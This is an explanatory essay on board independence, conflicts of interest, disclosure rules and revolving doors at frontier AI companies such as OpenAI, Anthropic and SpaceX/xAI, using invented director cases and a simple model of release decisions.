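# Board independence, conflicts of interest and revolving doors at frontier AI companies

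## What the boards of AI companies do and what counts as a conflict

A company's directors, who together form its board, hold final legal authority over it. Most directors of large companies have other jobs and meet a handful of times a year, more often in a crisis. At the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX (the owner of xAI), the directors decide who runs the company and may be able to stop the release of a model they consider dangerous, which hardly anyone else can do. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders at most AI laboratories can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

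Some of these directors own shares in the company they oversee, run businesses that might trade with it, or work for the government that tests its products. Others have no financial tie to it. Scripps News, in *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), put Anthropic's value at $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. At that value, even a 0.01% stake is worth $150 million, which is enough to matter to anyone.

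### The work of a board

Shareholders own a company's stock, but its board is responsible for running the business. In Delaware, where Anthropic and many other large American companies are incorporated, section 141 of the Delaware Code, *Board of directors*, requires every corporation's board to manage or direct its business and affairs, unless the law or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. Every other American state has an equivalent rule, according to a law textbook on Open Casebook, so the principle also applies to SpaceX, a Texas corporation.

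The board's most visible power is over the chief executive. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman without asking the investors. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in the company, learned of the decision a minute before the public did (Confino, 2023, *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*). Altman returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

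Boards also approve decisions that are too large to leave to managers. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) includes the budget, pay, stock options and a sale of the company among these. Directors oversee risk by deciding which reports managers must bring them and questioning the people who wrote them, rather than by testing models themselves. They can also delay or refuse a launch. OpenAI has given much of this work to the Safety and Security Committee of its parent nonprofit's board. Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a safety committee at board level.

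How a director got the seat often explains where the conflict of interest lies. Fan and Nguyen explain that venture capital firms usually insist on a board seat when they invest in a start-up, because a vote on the board is a concrete way to reduce the investment's risk. In a listed company, shareholders elect directors and can vote them out. OpenAI's investors in 2023 had neither seats nor votes, so they could only apply informal pressure, such as Microsoft withholding computing power or hiring the staff.

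### Care, loyalty and the public benefit corporation

Directors owe the company and its stockholders a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and pay attention, so a director who approves a $10 billion computing contract without reading it violates that duty. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interest ahead of their own. A director who approves the same contract because she owns part of the seller is disloyal even if she read it closely.

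Loyalty matters so much because courts defer to the decisions of directors who act loyally and carefully, and do not substitute their own commercial judgement. *The Delaware Way*, the state's own guide to its corporate law, calls this the "business judgment rule". If a director has a private interest in the outcome, the case for deference is weaker, and a judge may ask whether the deal was fair. A conflict of interest is a private interest or second duty that could sway how a person carries out a role. A director can have a conflict without acting on it, and many honest directors have several.

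Directors of an ordinary company owe their loyalty largely to the stockholders' financial interest. In an interview for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had distrusted him to run a public forum.

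A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that a company files before selling shares to the public, lists three things to balance but doesn't specify their weights: the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Experts told Ortutay that this arrangement gives the company wide leeway, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come only when the public benefit becomes costly.

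OpenAI's for-profit arm is also a PBC. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a commitment that the PBC's directors will consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security. On paper, at least, the directors will not balance the mission against other interests in those decisions.

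### Four legal forms

Whom a director owes loyalty to and who can remove her both depend on the company's legal form. The leading developers used four legal forms in late 2026.

| Developer | Legal form | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, over a PBC, OpenAI Group | The Foundation appoints all of the PBC's directors and can replace them at any time |
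| Anthropic | A listed PBC with a trust | The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority; stockholders elect the rest, with 50.1% of the votes in the hands of a company owned by the founders |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft | AI divisions of listed companies | Shareholders of the parent (Alphabet, Meta or Microsoft) elect the parent's board, which oversees the AI work along with everything else |
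| SpaceX, with xAI | A listed company under its founder's control | Elon Musk, through shares with ten votes each that elect a majority of the board |

A company's corporate form can change quickly. Fan and Nguyen analysed xAI as a separate start-up in the spring of 2025, but by February 2026 it had become a subsidiary of SpaceX (Fortune, 2026). SpaceX then went public in June and Anthropic in November. CBS News called Anthropic's $81.3 billion offering a record in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

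Listing did not give new shareholders control of Anthropic or SpaceX. Both companies describe themselves as "controlled companies", a status under Nasdaq's rules for companies in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. This status exempts them from some requirements on independent directors, and SpaceX said in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it would use such exemptions.

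### Five kinds of conflict

At least five kinds of conflict of interest occur at AI companies, though people often speak as if all of them were about shares. A rule that deals with one kind may not address the others.

- Equity in the company: Musk chairs SpaceX's board and owns a large holding of its stock, so a decision that lifts the share price enriches him.
- A stake in a supplier or customer: Vas Narasimhan, whom the Trust put on Anthropic's board, is chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, and would have an interest on both sides of any contract between the two companies.
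- A seat at a rival: a venture capitalist on the boards of two AI laboratories would hear one laboratory's release date on Monday and vote on the other's on Thursday.
- Duties to two entities at once: Musk also runs the carmaker Tesla, and in SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report for September, the company disclosed that it was evaluating a combination with Tesla, a deal in which a good price for one set of shareholders is a bad price for the other.
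- A past or hoped-for job: an official who tests an AI company's models while hoping to work there has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

The kinds of conflict overlap. Tesla bought $2 billion of xAI's preferred stock before xAI joined SpaceX, so Tesla's shareholders ended up with a holding in a subsidiary of another of Musk's companies. At OpenAI, most directors of the nonprofit also sit, by design, on the board of the company it controls. The OpenAI Foundation announced that two outside chief executives, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial group BNY, were joining both boards at once.

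The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal, which means staying out of the discussion and the vote on the matter concerned. Paul Christiano's appointment to the OpenAI Foundation's board is an example. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and, when the appointment was announced, was a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. He promised to recuse himself, as an adviser, from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This deals with the most obvious conflict, but it also takes an expert on evaluating models out of the government's evaluations. Recusal suits conflicts that affect only occasional decisions. If a conflict covers most of the job, the post loses much of its purpose, and if every director shares the conflict, nobody is left to vote.

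### Independent, disinterested, impartial

Companies often describe directors as "independent," but independence is different from financial disinterest and impartiality. An independent director is one who passes a stated test of having no disqualifying tie to the company, and the tests differ. A financially disinterested person holds no equity or other financial stake in the company. Impartiality is a readiness to decide on the merits, a state of mind that no form or register records.

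Suppose Joan Mercer, a retired insurance executive, joins the board of an AI company. She has never worked there and sells it nothing, so she passes the company's test of independence. But she owns $2 million of its shares, so she is not financially disinterested. The next year she gives the shares to a charity with no link to her or the company. She is now independent and disinterested, but she has spent months telling newspapers that the company's next model must reach hospitals by the spring, so she is unlikely to weigh a safety delay impartially. Then her brother becomes the company's finance chief. She still owns no shares, but she would now fail many tests of independence. Even so, she might have voted for the delay when she owned the $2 million of shares.

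A director can hold no equity in a company and still not be independent. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists all the nonprofit's directors as independent except Altman, the chief executive, whom the board is supposed to supervise. Altman reportedly took no equity when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Anthropic sets a stricter financial standard for the trustees who elect most of its board. They hold no equity, take no share of profits and are paid only for their time and service, but the standard does not cover friendships, convictions or ambitions.

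### Opposite worries about money

One worry about AI boards is that a director whose wealth rises with the share price has a reason to favour an early release and to doubt the evidence against it. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want the person who challenges a decision to have pay and promotion prospects that do not depend on its approval. The stake can also belong to an institution that the director governs. After the restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time, so even a Foundation director who owns no shares governs a charity whose wealth depends on the company's success.

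The opposite worry is that directors have little at stake, since if the company collapses they lose only a part-time post, while employees and investors lose far more. Critics of OpenAI's 2023 board made this argument. Karen Brenner of New York University told Confino that it was unusual for the people who provide so much capital to have no voice in how a company uses it. Confino judged that a board with duties to shareholders would not ordinarily have risked losing most of the staff. Defenders can answer that the board was designed to have this freedom, because a board that can never accept a heavy commercial loss is unable to stop a profitable but dangerous product.

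The disagreement is partly about whether releasing a dangerous model is a worse mistake than wrecking a sound company, and partly about whether anything other than money makes directors careful. Rosenbacke and colleagues think personal accountability can. They argue that a person in control must have "something to lose" by failing to act, and the loss they have in mind comes from having to answer by name, on the record, for each decision. A director could face that loss without owning shares. But boards decide collectively, which may spread the responsibility so thinly that no director feels it.

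### The revolving door

When people move between AI companies and the bodies that regulate, test or oversee them, they can weaken a check outside the boardroom. Rules on directors' shareholdings do not address this separate problem. An official may go easy on a future employer. A former official knows whom to call and may still have old colleagues' trust in private negotiations. But few people understand frontier AI well, and a government that refused to hire from AI companies would struggle to judge what those companies tell it. Companies have a similar reason to appoint former officials. When Anthropic announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar would join its Trust, the Trust's chair cited his background in law, governance and international affairs.

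### What the evidence can bear

Outsiders cannot watch a board deliberate, so the case for or against a given arrangement rests on indirect evidence. Legal rules set minimum standards for which ties disqualify a director and which deals a company must disclose, but meeting them does not show that a director thinks independently. Company documents show who formally holds which powers, but the company chooses what to publish. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis from the month before the listing, traces who elected each director, but its account of how stockholders might dissolve the Trust is a presumption because the trust agreement was not public. Securities filings are more reliable because a company faces legal liability for false statements in them. They are still the company's own account, and Anthropic's carries the standard warning that the regulator has not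 ruled on its accuracy.

Court records and official inquiries can reveal private messages and sworn testimony that no company would volunteer. They exist only where somebody sued or investigated, and each side selects the evidence that helps its case. Histories of particular boards show what directors did when money and mission conflicted, which no charter can show. But there are few such episodes, and accounts differ even on simple facts. Fan and Nguyen report that nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees backed the 2023 letter against the board, while Confino reports more than 700 of about 750.

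Career records show when a person changed jobs, but not whether the old job changed any decision. For example, a lobbying registration for Anthropic with the Clerk of the House of Representatives lists a lobbyist's earlier post as chief of staff to a member of Congress, because lobbyists must disclose certain government jobs held in the previous twenty years.

Theoretical models and statistical studies can apply to more than one company. A model of incentives can show what a director with a given stake would gain from each choice, but not how strongly real directors respond to those gains or what else they care about. Statistical studies measure how directors' ties correlate with results across hundreds of firms. These correlations are hard to interpret because companies choose their directors, and a troubled firm may recruit independent ones because of its troubles. Almost all the data also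 come from industries whose worst failures are smaller than those AI developers say they fear.

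## What theory predicts about directors with and without a financial stake

Suppose an AI company worth $190 billion can either release a new model now, which would raise its value to $200 billion, or hold it back for more tests, which would leave its value unchanged. Releasing now carries a 1% chance of an accident that would make the company's shares worthless and cause the public $2 trillion in uncompensated losses. Waiting removes that risk.

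Shareholders should want the release, because it raises the company's expected value to 99% of $200 billion, or $198 billion, which is $8 billion more than if the company waits. The public's expected loss is 1% of $2 trillion, or $20 billion, which exceeds the shareholders' expected gain by $12 billion. A director's decision may depend on whether she owns shares and on who can remove her.

### The case for a stake

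Agency theory, the part of economics that studies people who act on behalf of others, starts from the fact that directors make decisions about other people's money. If a director approves a bad decision without scrutiny, the owners bear most of the loss. Directors may do this because careful work is tiring, dissent is unpleasant, and owners see little of what happens in a boardroom. The theory's first remedy is to give directors shares, so that they bear part of every loss. The second is to let owners replace directors, so that those who neglect their work risk losing their seats.

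The theory also gives a reason for directors to answer to shareholders in particular. Employees, lenders and suppliers have contracts for agreed sums, while shareholders receive whatever is left once the company has paid everyone else, which is why lawyers call them "residual claimants". On this view, shareholders gain from every good decision and lose from every bad one, so they have the strongest reason to want decisions made well.

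Suppose a director owns 0.01% of the company in the example, a holding worth $19 million. The release would earn her $1 million if all goes well and cost her the whole $19 million if there is an accident. This is a good bet for her only if the risk of an accident is below 5%, so she has a personal reason to find out whether the managers' figure of 1% is right. A director without shares would lose no money by accepting that figure unchecked.

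Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, come close to this position. They discuss OpenAI's dismissal of Altman in 2023 and the 2021 decision by the board of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's not to renew its Israeli licence, against the wishes of its owner, Unilever. They doubt that either crisis would have happened if people with value at risk had appointed the directors and could hold them to account.

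### Harm that falls on outsiders

The argument's weak point is its claim that shareholders bear the losses from every bad decision. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, calls this "nonsense" in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025). He points out that companies regularly pay out profits, so shareholders often recover more than they invested from a company that never fully compensates society for the damage it did. His examples include tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded petrol.

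In the invented case, the shareholding director refuses the release if the chance of an accident is above 5%. A director who also counted the public's losses would refuse it above about 0.45%. When the chance is between those two figures, the shares give a director a reason to approve a release that does more harm than good. Giving her more shares would not close the gap, because it would multiply her gains and losses equally and still leave out the public's losses.

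The case for disinterested directors is that a director who owns no shares, and whom investors cannot remove, has no private reason to ignore the $2 trillion. Morley, Berger and Simmerman made this argument for Anthropic's version in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* in October 2023. They explain that Anthropic's founders believe AI may soon become immensely powerful, while the laws and norms that constrain other powerful technologies do not yet limit the companies developing it. The company therefore wanted its own governance to constrain it, so it gave the power to elect most of its board to trustees whose shares carry only a very small financial claim.

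Morley, Berger and Simmerman helped design and draft the Trust as Anthropic's outside counsel, so they write as well-informed advocates. They do not claim that disinterest is enough. The trustees serve one-year terms and must consult the company about new appointments. A supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust without the trustees' consent, a provision critics call a "kill switch". Morley and colleagues describe the Trust as "a kind of modest experiment". They also report the founders' belief that safety and commercial success go together. If that is right, the trustees will seldom have to choose between them.

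A director without shares has one less reason to decide badly, but she earns the same fee whether the company releases the model or waits, so her pay doesn't reward a good decision. If she cares about the public's losses and judges the odds correctly, she will make the company wait. If she is busy and trusts the chief executive, she will approve the release. If she mainly fears being blamed for a disaster, she may refuse even a release with a 0.1% risk, which in this example would do $7.8 billion more good than harm.

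Strine doubts that independence from the company makes directors much more willing to resist its management. He thinks governance rules have valued independence above knowledge of the industry, and that independent directors are tempted to see themselves as "bit players" in a production scripted by the chief executive. He would rely more on outside regulation, including, at least at first, strict liability for companies whose AI harms others. If a company could not pay, its individual investors would have to. If the owners in the example had to cover the whole $2 trillion, the shareholding director would also refuse at 0.45%. Her shares would then have the effect that agency theory predicts, although collecting $2 trillion from the owners would be difficult.

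### Directors who do too little

The most common criticism of boards like OpenAI's is that disinterested directors will fail to hold out against people who have a stake in the company. Fried and Reiter collect several versions of this criticism. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School argues that a company that needs so much cash from investors will struggle to restrain the profit motive, however creative its structure. Gad Weiss describes three sources of pressure. Venture capitalists who pay in stages can use the next payment to make safety a lower priority, a large technology partner can use its influence for its own ends, and a founder the company depends on can resist the board. Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir conclude that directors appointed to serve the public interest usually lack shareholder backing or financial leverage, which leaves their influence "largely symbolic".

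The fullest version is *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*'s survey of AI law. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the phrase "amoral drift" to describe how listed companies shed their social commitments. For example, a bidder might offer a high price for a clean company because it plans to make more money by polluting. A small shareholder may dislike the plan, but her few votes will not decide the outcome, so she does not feel responsible for it and sells. Directors who want to keep control anticipate such bids and start polluting first. Hart and Zingales suggest taking power away from shareholders, for example through shares with unequal votes or a board like a charitable foundation's.

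OpenAI and Anthropic did roughly that, but the chapter argues that they guarded against the wrong people. Start-ups have little cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them, so they pay their staff, and sometimes their suppliers, partly in equity. Employees who live on a salary want a stable employer, but those with large equity stakes stand to gain so much from success that they will accept a greater risk of failure. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, which raised the value of its staff's equity. The chapter calls such people "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as any shareholder does, and they can also cripple the company by leaving. Microsoft, as a supplier, was in the same position. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

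Suppose that employees own a fifth of the company in the example and the disinterested director votes to wait. The delay costs the employees $1.6 billion in expected gains. If they threaten to leave for a competitor, she has to choose between approving the release and losing the staff. Owning no shares removes her financial incentive to approve the release, but it gives her no leverage over the employees.

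It may also leave her badly informed. The chapter speculates that OpenAI's nonprofit board misjudged how employees and Microsoft would react to Altman's dismissal because it had no ties to shareholders. The legal checks on Anthropic's trustees do not guard against weakness either. Stockholders can sue to enforce the Trust, and they might well sue trustees who damage the company, but they have no reason to sue trustees who allow an unsafe but profitable strategy.

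The chapter considers two ways of changing the incentives and finds problems with both. A company could give employees more shares if it meets safety goals, but somebody has to measure safety, and research has found that executives nearly always hit their environmental and social targets. The shares would also usually vest after three years, while some of the feared dangers may take decades to appear. Alternatively, a company could pay its staff in cash and raise money through bonds that penalise it for abandoning its mission, but few investors want to buy such bonds.

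The argument rests heavily on one episode, OpenAI's in 2023. The chapter also treated OpenAI and Anthropic as private companies without many small shareholders. Anthropic now has many, so the original theory of Hart and Zingales applies to it more directly, although no hostile bidder can succeed while the founders vote their majority together. Fried and Reiter cite a more recent event that fits the criticism. In February 2026 Anthropic said it would no longer pause work on a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better. That could reflect a board giving way to commercial pressure or a sincere judgement that pausing alone would protect nobody.

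### Directors who do too much

Fried and Reiter agree that disinterested directors may do too little, but they focus more on the opposite danger. They examine the "mission guardian", a self-appointed overseer who can override investors for the sake of a mission. A company can measure profit and reward directors for it, but it has no comparable measure of benefit to humanity, so it cannot write a contract that pays guardians for achieving it. Investors cannot replace the guardians either, so a guardian with poor judgement loses neither money nor her seat. Fried and Reiter call such people "agents without principals". They can cause what the paper calls "double trouble", where investors lose money and the mission suffers too.

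This can happen even when a guardian is right about the danger. Suppose the director blocks the release and the engineers take their work to a rival that tests less. The rival then launches a similar model with a 2% risk of the same accident. The investors lose their $8 billion, and the public's expected loss rises from $20 billion to $40 billion.

Fried and Reiter think a removal clause like Anthropic's reduces this risk. But if investors can remove a director who owns no shares, and they care only about their own shares, they will want the $8 billion, and a director who wants to keep her seat will vote as if she were a shareholder. The clause would then defeat the purpose of her having no financial stake. Fried and Reiter reply that investors are unlikely to use the clause when humanity is at risk, partly because they would fear public criticism or government intervention, so it would mainly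 deter guardians from acting unreasonably.

One reason to doubt this is that the small shareholder Hart and Zingales describe does not feel responsible for a result her vote will not decide. A high threshold for removal gives the director some protection. If removal took 80% of the votes, the director could block the release for as long as holders of just over 20% supported her. Fried and Reiter accept that the clause makes guardians more likely to do too little.

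Fried and Reiter disclose that Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration linked to one of the conflicts they analyse, but they do not say which conflict or which side he worked for. Most of the paper's facts come from court filings and press reports that anyone can check, so his involvement matters more for its judgements, such as its view that the Ben & Jerry's directors went beyond the company's historical social mission.

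### How much three companies can show

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined investors with guardians whose mission sharply conflicts with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The two without a removal clause both had a public crisis. This is a very small sample, though Fortune (2026) presented it as a track record when Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing. Guardians and owners at Ben & Jerry's kept their quarrels private for two decades, and by late 2026 the three companies had spent a combined 35 years or so under guardians, with two crises. The sample also includes no ordinary boards for comparison, and those have disasters too. Strine recalls the energy trader Enron, whose mostly respectable directors apparently did not know that its supposed hedges against a fall in its share price were backed by its own shares.

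I find the causal story less convincing than the warning. In both crises the mission suffered because others defeated the guardians. Unilever gave the Israeli licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream, and OpenAI's staff and investors brought Altman back. This could mean that the guardians had too little power, which would be an argument against a removal clause. *Amoral Drift* describes the OpenAI episode largely as the defeat of a weak board, while Fried and Reiter see it as the recklessness of an unaccountable one. Both readings fit, because the board acted boldly on a Friday and had given in by the following Wednesday. Fried and Reiter also concede that the directors may have had motives other than safety.

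Fried and Reiter's comparison with companies controlled by foundations is more useful. A charitable trust whose trustees choose their own successors holds about 80% of the votes in the Hershey Company, the American chocolate maker. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which also has a self-appointed board, appoints a majority of the directors of Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker. Neither company has had a crisis like OpenAI's. Fried and Reiter say this should not reassure OpenAI's investors, because the Hershey trust exists to fund a school and the Danish foundation largely to fund research and other good causes. Both therefore need their companies to make money, while the OpenAI Foundation's mission may require it to give up profit.

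That distinction is sound, but it narrows the theory. If self-appointed controllers whom investors cannot remove have run Hershey and Novo Nordisk without such a crisis, then lack of accountability is not enough to cause one. The mission must also conflict with profit. *Amoral Drift* cites research finding that foundation-owned companies do relatively well financially, and suggests that they do best when the foundation's directors think of themselves as "virtual owners". It expresses doubt that Anthropic's trustees, who serve one-year terms, will come to see themselves that way.

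Hershey's trustees have to care about profit because the school needs the money, whether or not they own shares themselves. Their interests still don't fully match those of Hershey's other investors, and Fried and Reiter acknowledge research that found the trust's control costly to those investors. The OpenAI Foundation is partly in the trust's position because it owns 26% of the company. Fried and Reiter expect that holding, along with strong competitors and engineers who can leave, to make the foundation's present directors more likely to do too little than too much in the short run. They expect the risk of doing too much to grow over decades, as new people take the seats. They say they do not know whether having guardians whom investors cannot remove is, on balance, good for society in OpenAI's case.

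### What one could observe

The theories overlap, but they lead to different expectations about how boards behave.

| Theory | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agency theory | Directors who own shares or face removal question managers harder and wreck fewer companies | Boards with large stakes blunder into disasters as often as boards without them |
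| The case for disinterest | Directors without shares sometimes refuse a profitable release; directors with shares rarely do unless the company itself is in danger | Both kinds of board approve the same releases |
| "Too little" | Safety promises loosen when the company needs money or a rival launches; guardians who clash with staff or suppliers back down | Guardians impose a costly delay and it lasts |
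| "Too much" | Quiet years end in a sudden public fight that hurts both investors and the mission, mostly where investors cannot remove the guardians | Guardians block something, investors lose money and the mission gains |

Fried and Reiter expect few companies to install guardians whom investors cannot remove, and expect any that do appoint guardians to copy Anthropic's clause. Anyone can test this prediction by reading the charters of new AI companies, though the charters would only show what founders and investors will agree to, which may differ from what protects the public.

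The other predictions are harder to test because a board that never objects is consistent with nearly all of them. If Anthropic's directors never refuse a release, they may be too weak to do so, they may fear the removal clause, or no release may have deserved refusal. A refusal that cost a great deal of money and held despite protests from staff and investors would be much more informative, especially if the company published the directors' estimate of the risk.

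## What companies must disclose and what outside reviews find

American law requires some companies to publish their directors' business ties, depending mainly on whether the public can buy their shares. A listed company reports on its directors every year, and a charity files a tax return that anyone can read, but a private company can keep almost everything confidential. The law does not require a company to publish how its directors voted on a product launch.

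An invented case shows how the rules differ. Ruth Kessler is a director of an AI company and owns 5% of a firm that makes cooling equipment for data centres. She does not work for the firm or sit on its board. The firm's revenue is $2 billion a year. In March 2027 the AI company awards it a $200 million contract, to be paid at $50 million a year. Kessler's 5% share of the contract is $10 million, so she has a conflict of interest in any vote on it.

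### Deals with directors at listed companies

Regulation S-K, issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), lists what companies must put in their filings. Its Item 404 covers related-party transactions, which are deals between a company and its directors, officers or large owners, or businesses in which they have an interest. eCFR's *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons* requires a company to describe any such deal worth more than $120,000 if the related person has a "material interest" in it. The company must name the person, explain the connection, and give the approximate value of the deal and of the person's share. Related persons include close relatives and anyone who shares a director's home, apart from tenants and employees, but not close friends or former business partners.

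The cooling contract is more than 1,600 times the $120,000 threshold, but the AI company would not have to report it under Item 404. A person has no indirect material interest in a deal if her only link to the other corporation is a shareholding, and she and all other related persons together own less than 10% of it. Kessler could also join the cooling firm's board without losing this exemption. She would lose it if another director of the AI company owned 6% of the cooling firm, bringing their combined stake to 11%. The AI company would then have to judge whether her interest was material. If it was, the company would disclose her name, the contract's full $200 million value and her $10 million share. The exemption is narrower when the supplier is a partnership, and a general partner cannot use it.

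A cut-off makes sense because many directors own small stakes in many companies, and listing them all would obscure the few that matter. But when a supplier is very large, the percentage a director owns is a poor measure of how tempted they might be. For example, a 9% stake in a $50 billion chip maker is worth $4.5 billion.

Companies usually give this information in the proxy statement, which they send to shareholders before the annual meeting. If the AI company's financial year ends in December, its shareholders would read about deals from March 2027 in the spring of 2028. A company that is going public must cover three financial years in its S-1, so a listing can reveal older deals. Companies must also describe how they review related-party transactions and identify any reportable deal that was not reviewed or that broke the review rules. They do not have to list each time a director recused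 herself, so the filings may not show whether Kessler did.

The SEC may change these rules. In early 2026 one of its commissioners, Mark Uyeda, suggested raising the thresholds in Item 404 or adopting a "more principles-based approach to materiality", according to the law firm Haynes Boone (2026). The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) would also amend Item 404. The SEC published that proposal on 13 November 2026 and is taking comments, and the existing requirements remain in force, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). A higher dollar threshold would make little difference to contracts as large as AI computing deals, but any change to the 10% exemption would matter more.

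### Who counts as independent

Item 407 requires a company to name the directors it considers independent, but leaves the definition of independence to the stock exchanges. According to eCFR's *Corporate governance*, a listed company uses its exchange's test, and a company applying for a listing uses the test of the exchange it has applied to. An unlisted company that has to make the disclosure may choose an exchange's test, but must apply the same one to every director.

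For each independent director, the company must also describe, "by specific category or type", any ties the board considered that were not disclosed under Item 404. This description may be the only public trace of Kessler's stake, and it could be a single sentence saying that the board had considered her minority shareholding in a supplier. It must be detailed enough to explain the nature of the tie, but the rule does not require a dollar value.

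Both of the main American stock exchanges require boards to judge whether a director is independent, and both also have fixed rules that disqualify some directors from counting as independent. NYSE's *Listed Company Manual* (2026) allows a board to call a director independent only if it finds that she has no material relationship with the company, including as a shareholder of an organisation that deals with it. Kessler's fellow directors would therefore have to decide whether her stake was material. Nasdaq's Rule 5605 excludes anyone whose relationship with the company would, in the board's opinion, interfere with independent judgement. The fixed rules are similar at the two exchanges, except for those on business dealings.

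| Tie to the company | NYSE | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|
| The director worked for it | Within the last three years | Within the last three years |
| It paid the director for something other than board service | More than $120,000 in any twelve months of the last three years | More than $120,000 in any twelve months of the last three years |
| It does business with the director's other firm | The director is an employee there, and yearly payments exceed $1 million or 2% of that firm's revenue, whichever is greater | The director is a partner, executive officer or controlling shareholder there, and yearly payments exceed $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater |

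Kessler passes all the fixed tests because she neither works for the cooling firm nor controls it. If she were its finance chief, whether she passed would depend on the exchange. The NYSE limit would be 2% of $2 billion, or $40 million, so annual payments of $50 million would disqualify her. Nasdaq's limit would be $100 million, so the same payments would not disqualify her under its fixed rule. If the AI company paid the whole $200 million in one year, she would fail both tests. Anthropic and SpaceX are subject to Nasdaq's rules.

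The stock exchanges are mainly concerned with whether directors can challenge the chief executive. The NYSE manual says that because "the concern is independence from management", even a large shareholding does not by itself rule out independence. A venture capitalist whose fund owns $5 billion of an AI company's stock can therefore qualify as an independent director despite that financial interest.

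The NYSE test does not count gifts to charities as business payments. A company must still disclose them if an independent director is an executive officer of the charity and the gifts in any one year exceeded $1 million or 2% of the charity's revenue, whichever is greater. For example, an AI company would have to disclose a grant above that threshold to a research institute whose president was one of the company's independent directors.

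A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors, and it does not need fully independent committees to choose directors and set executives' pay. It must still have an audit committee that meets the independence rules and disclose which exemptions it uses. Other newly listed companies on the NYSE have a year to reach an independent majority. At a controlled company, Kessler could fail the independence test and keep her seat without putting the company in breach.

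Item 407 also requires disclosures that reveal more about a board's habits than the independence label does. Companies must report how often the board met and name any director who attended fewer than 75% of the meetings. For most new candidates, companies must also disclose what category of person recommended them, and the eCFR text lists the chief executive as one category. A candidate recommended by the chief executive, whom she would be responsible for supervising, can still pass every independence test.

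### What happens in court

A finding that a director is independent also matters in Delaware's courts. Section 144 of the Delaware Code covers deals in which a director or controlling stockholder has an interest. The state rewrote it in March 2025, through Senate Bill 21, to protect more of these deals from lawsuits. The law now protects a deal that benefits a director if a majority of the disinterested directors approve it in good faith and with knowledge of the material facts, if disinterested stockholders approve it in an informed vote, or if the deal is proven fair.

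Delaware's courts now defer to the board on most deals with a controlling stockholder if either a committee of disinterested directors or a majority of the votes cast by disinterested stockholders approves the deal. The courts previously required both approvals, and Delaware's statute still requires both when the controller takes the company private.

At a listed company, the new section presumes that a director is disinterested in a deal if she is not a party to it and the board has found her independent under the exchange's rules. The two companies are the parties to the cooling contract, so this presumption could protect Kessler in a vote on it. A stockholder could overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" showing a material interest. Her stake might well be enough, but the proxy statement may have disclosed only that she owned part of an unnamed supplier.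 The stockholder could ask to inspect the company's records, which under another part of the 2025 law include directors' independence questionnaires, but he would need to show a proper purpose.

Stockholders argued in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* that the amendments violated Delaware's constitution. The state's Supreme Court upheld them in early 2026. The amendments cover Anthropic but not SpaceX, which is incorporated in Texas.

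### Seats on two competing boards

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a federal antitrust law of 1914, bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations at once, an arrangement called an interlock. The ban applies whether or not the person passes on any secrets, but only to companies above certain size thresholds, which the Federal Trade Commission adjusts each year. Each company must have capital of more than about $50 million, as every leading AI developer does. The ban does not cover Kessler's stake in a maker of cooling equipment, because that company does not compete with its customer.

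The act makes an exception for interlocks where one company's sales in competition with the other are less than 2% of its total sales. For a technology group with $400 billion in annual sales, that limit is $8 billion, so a person could sit on both its board and an AI laboratory's while the two competed for several billion dollars of business.

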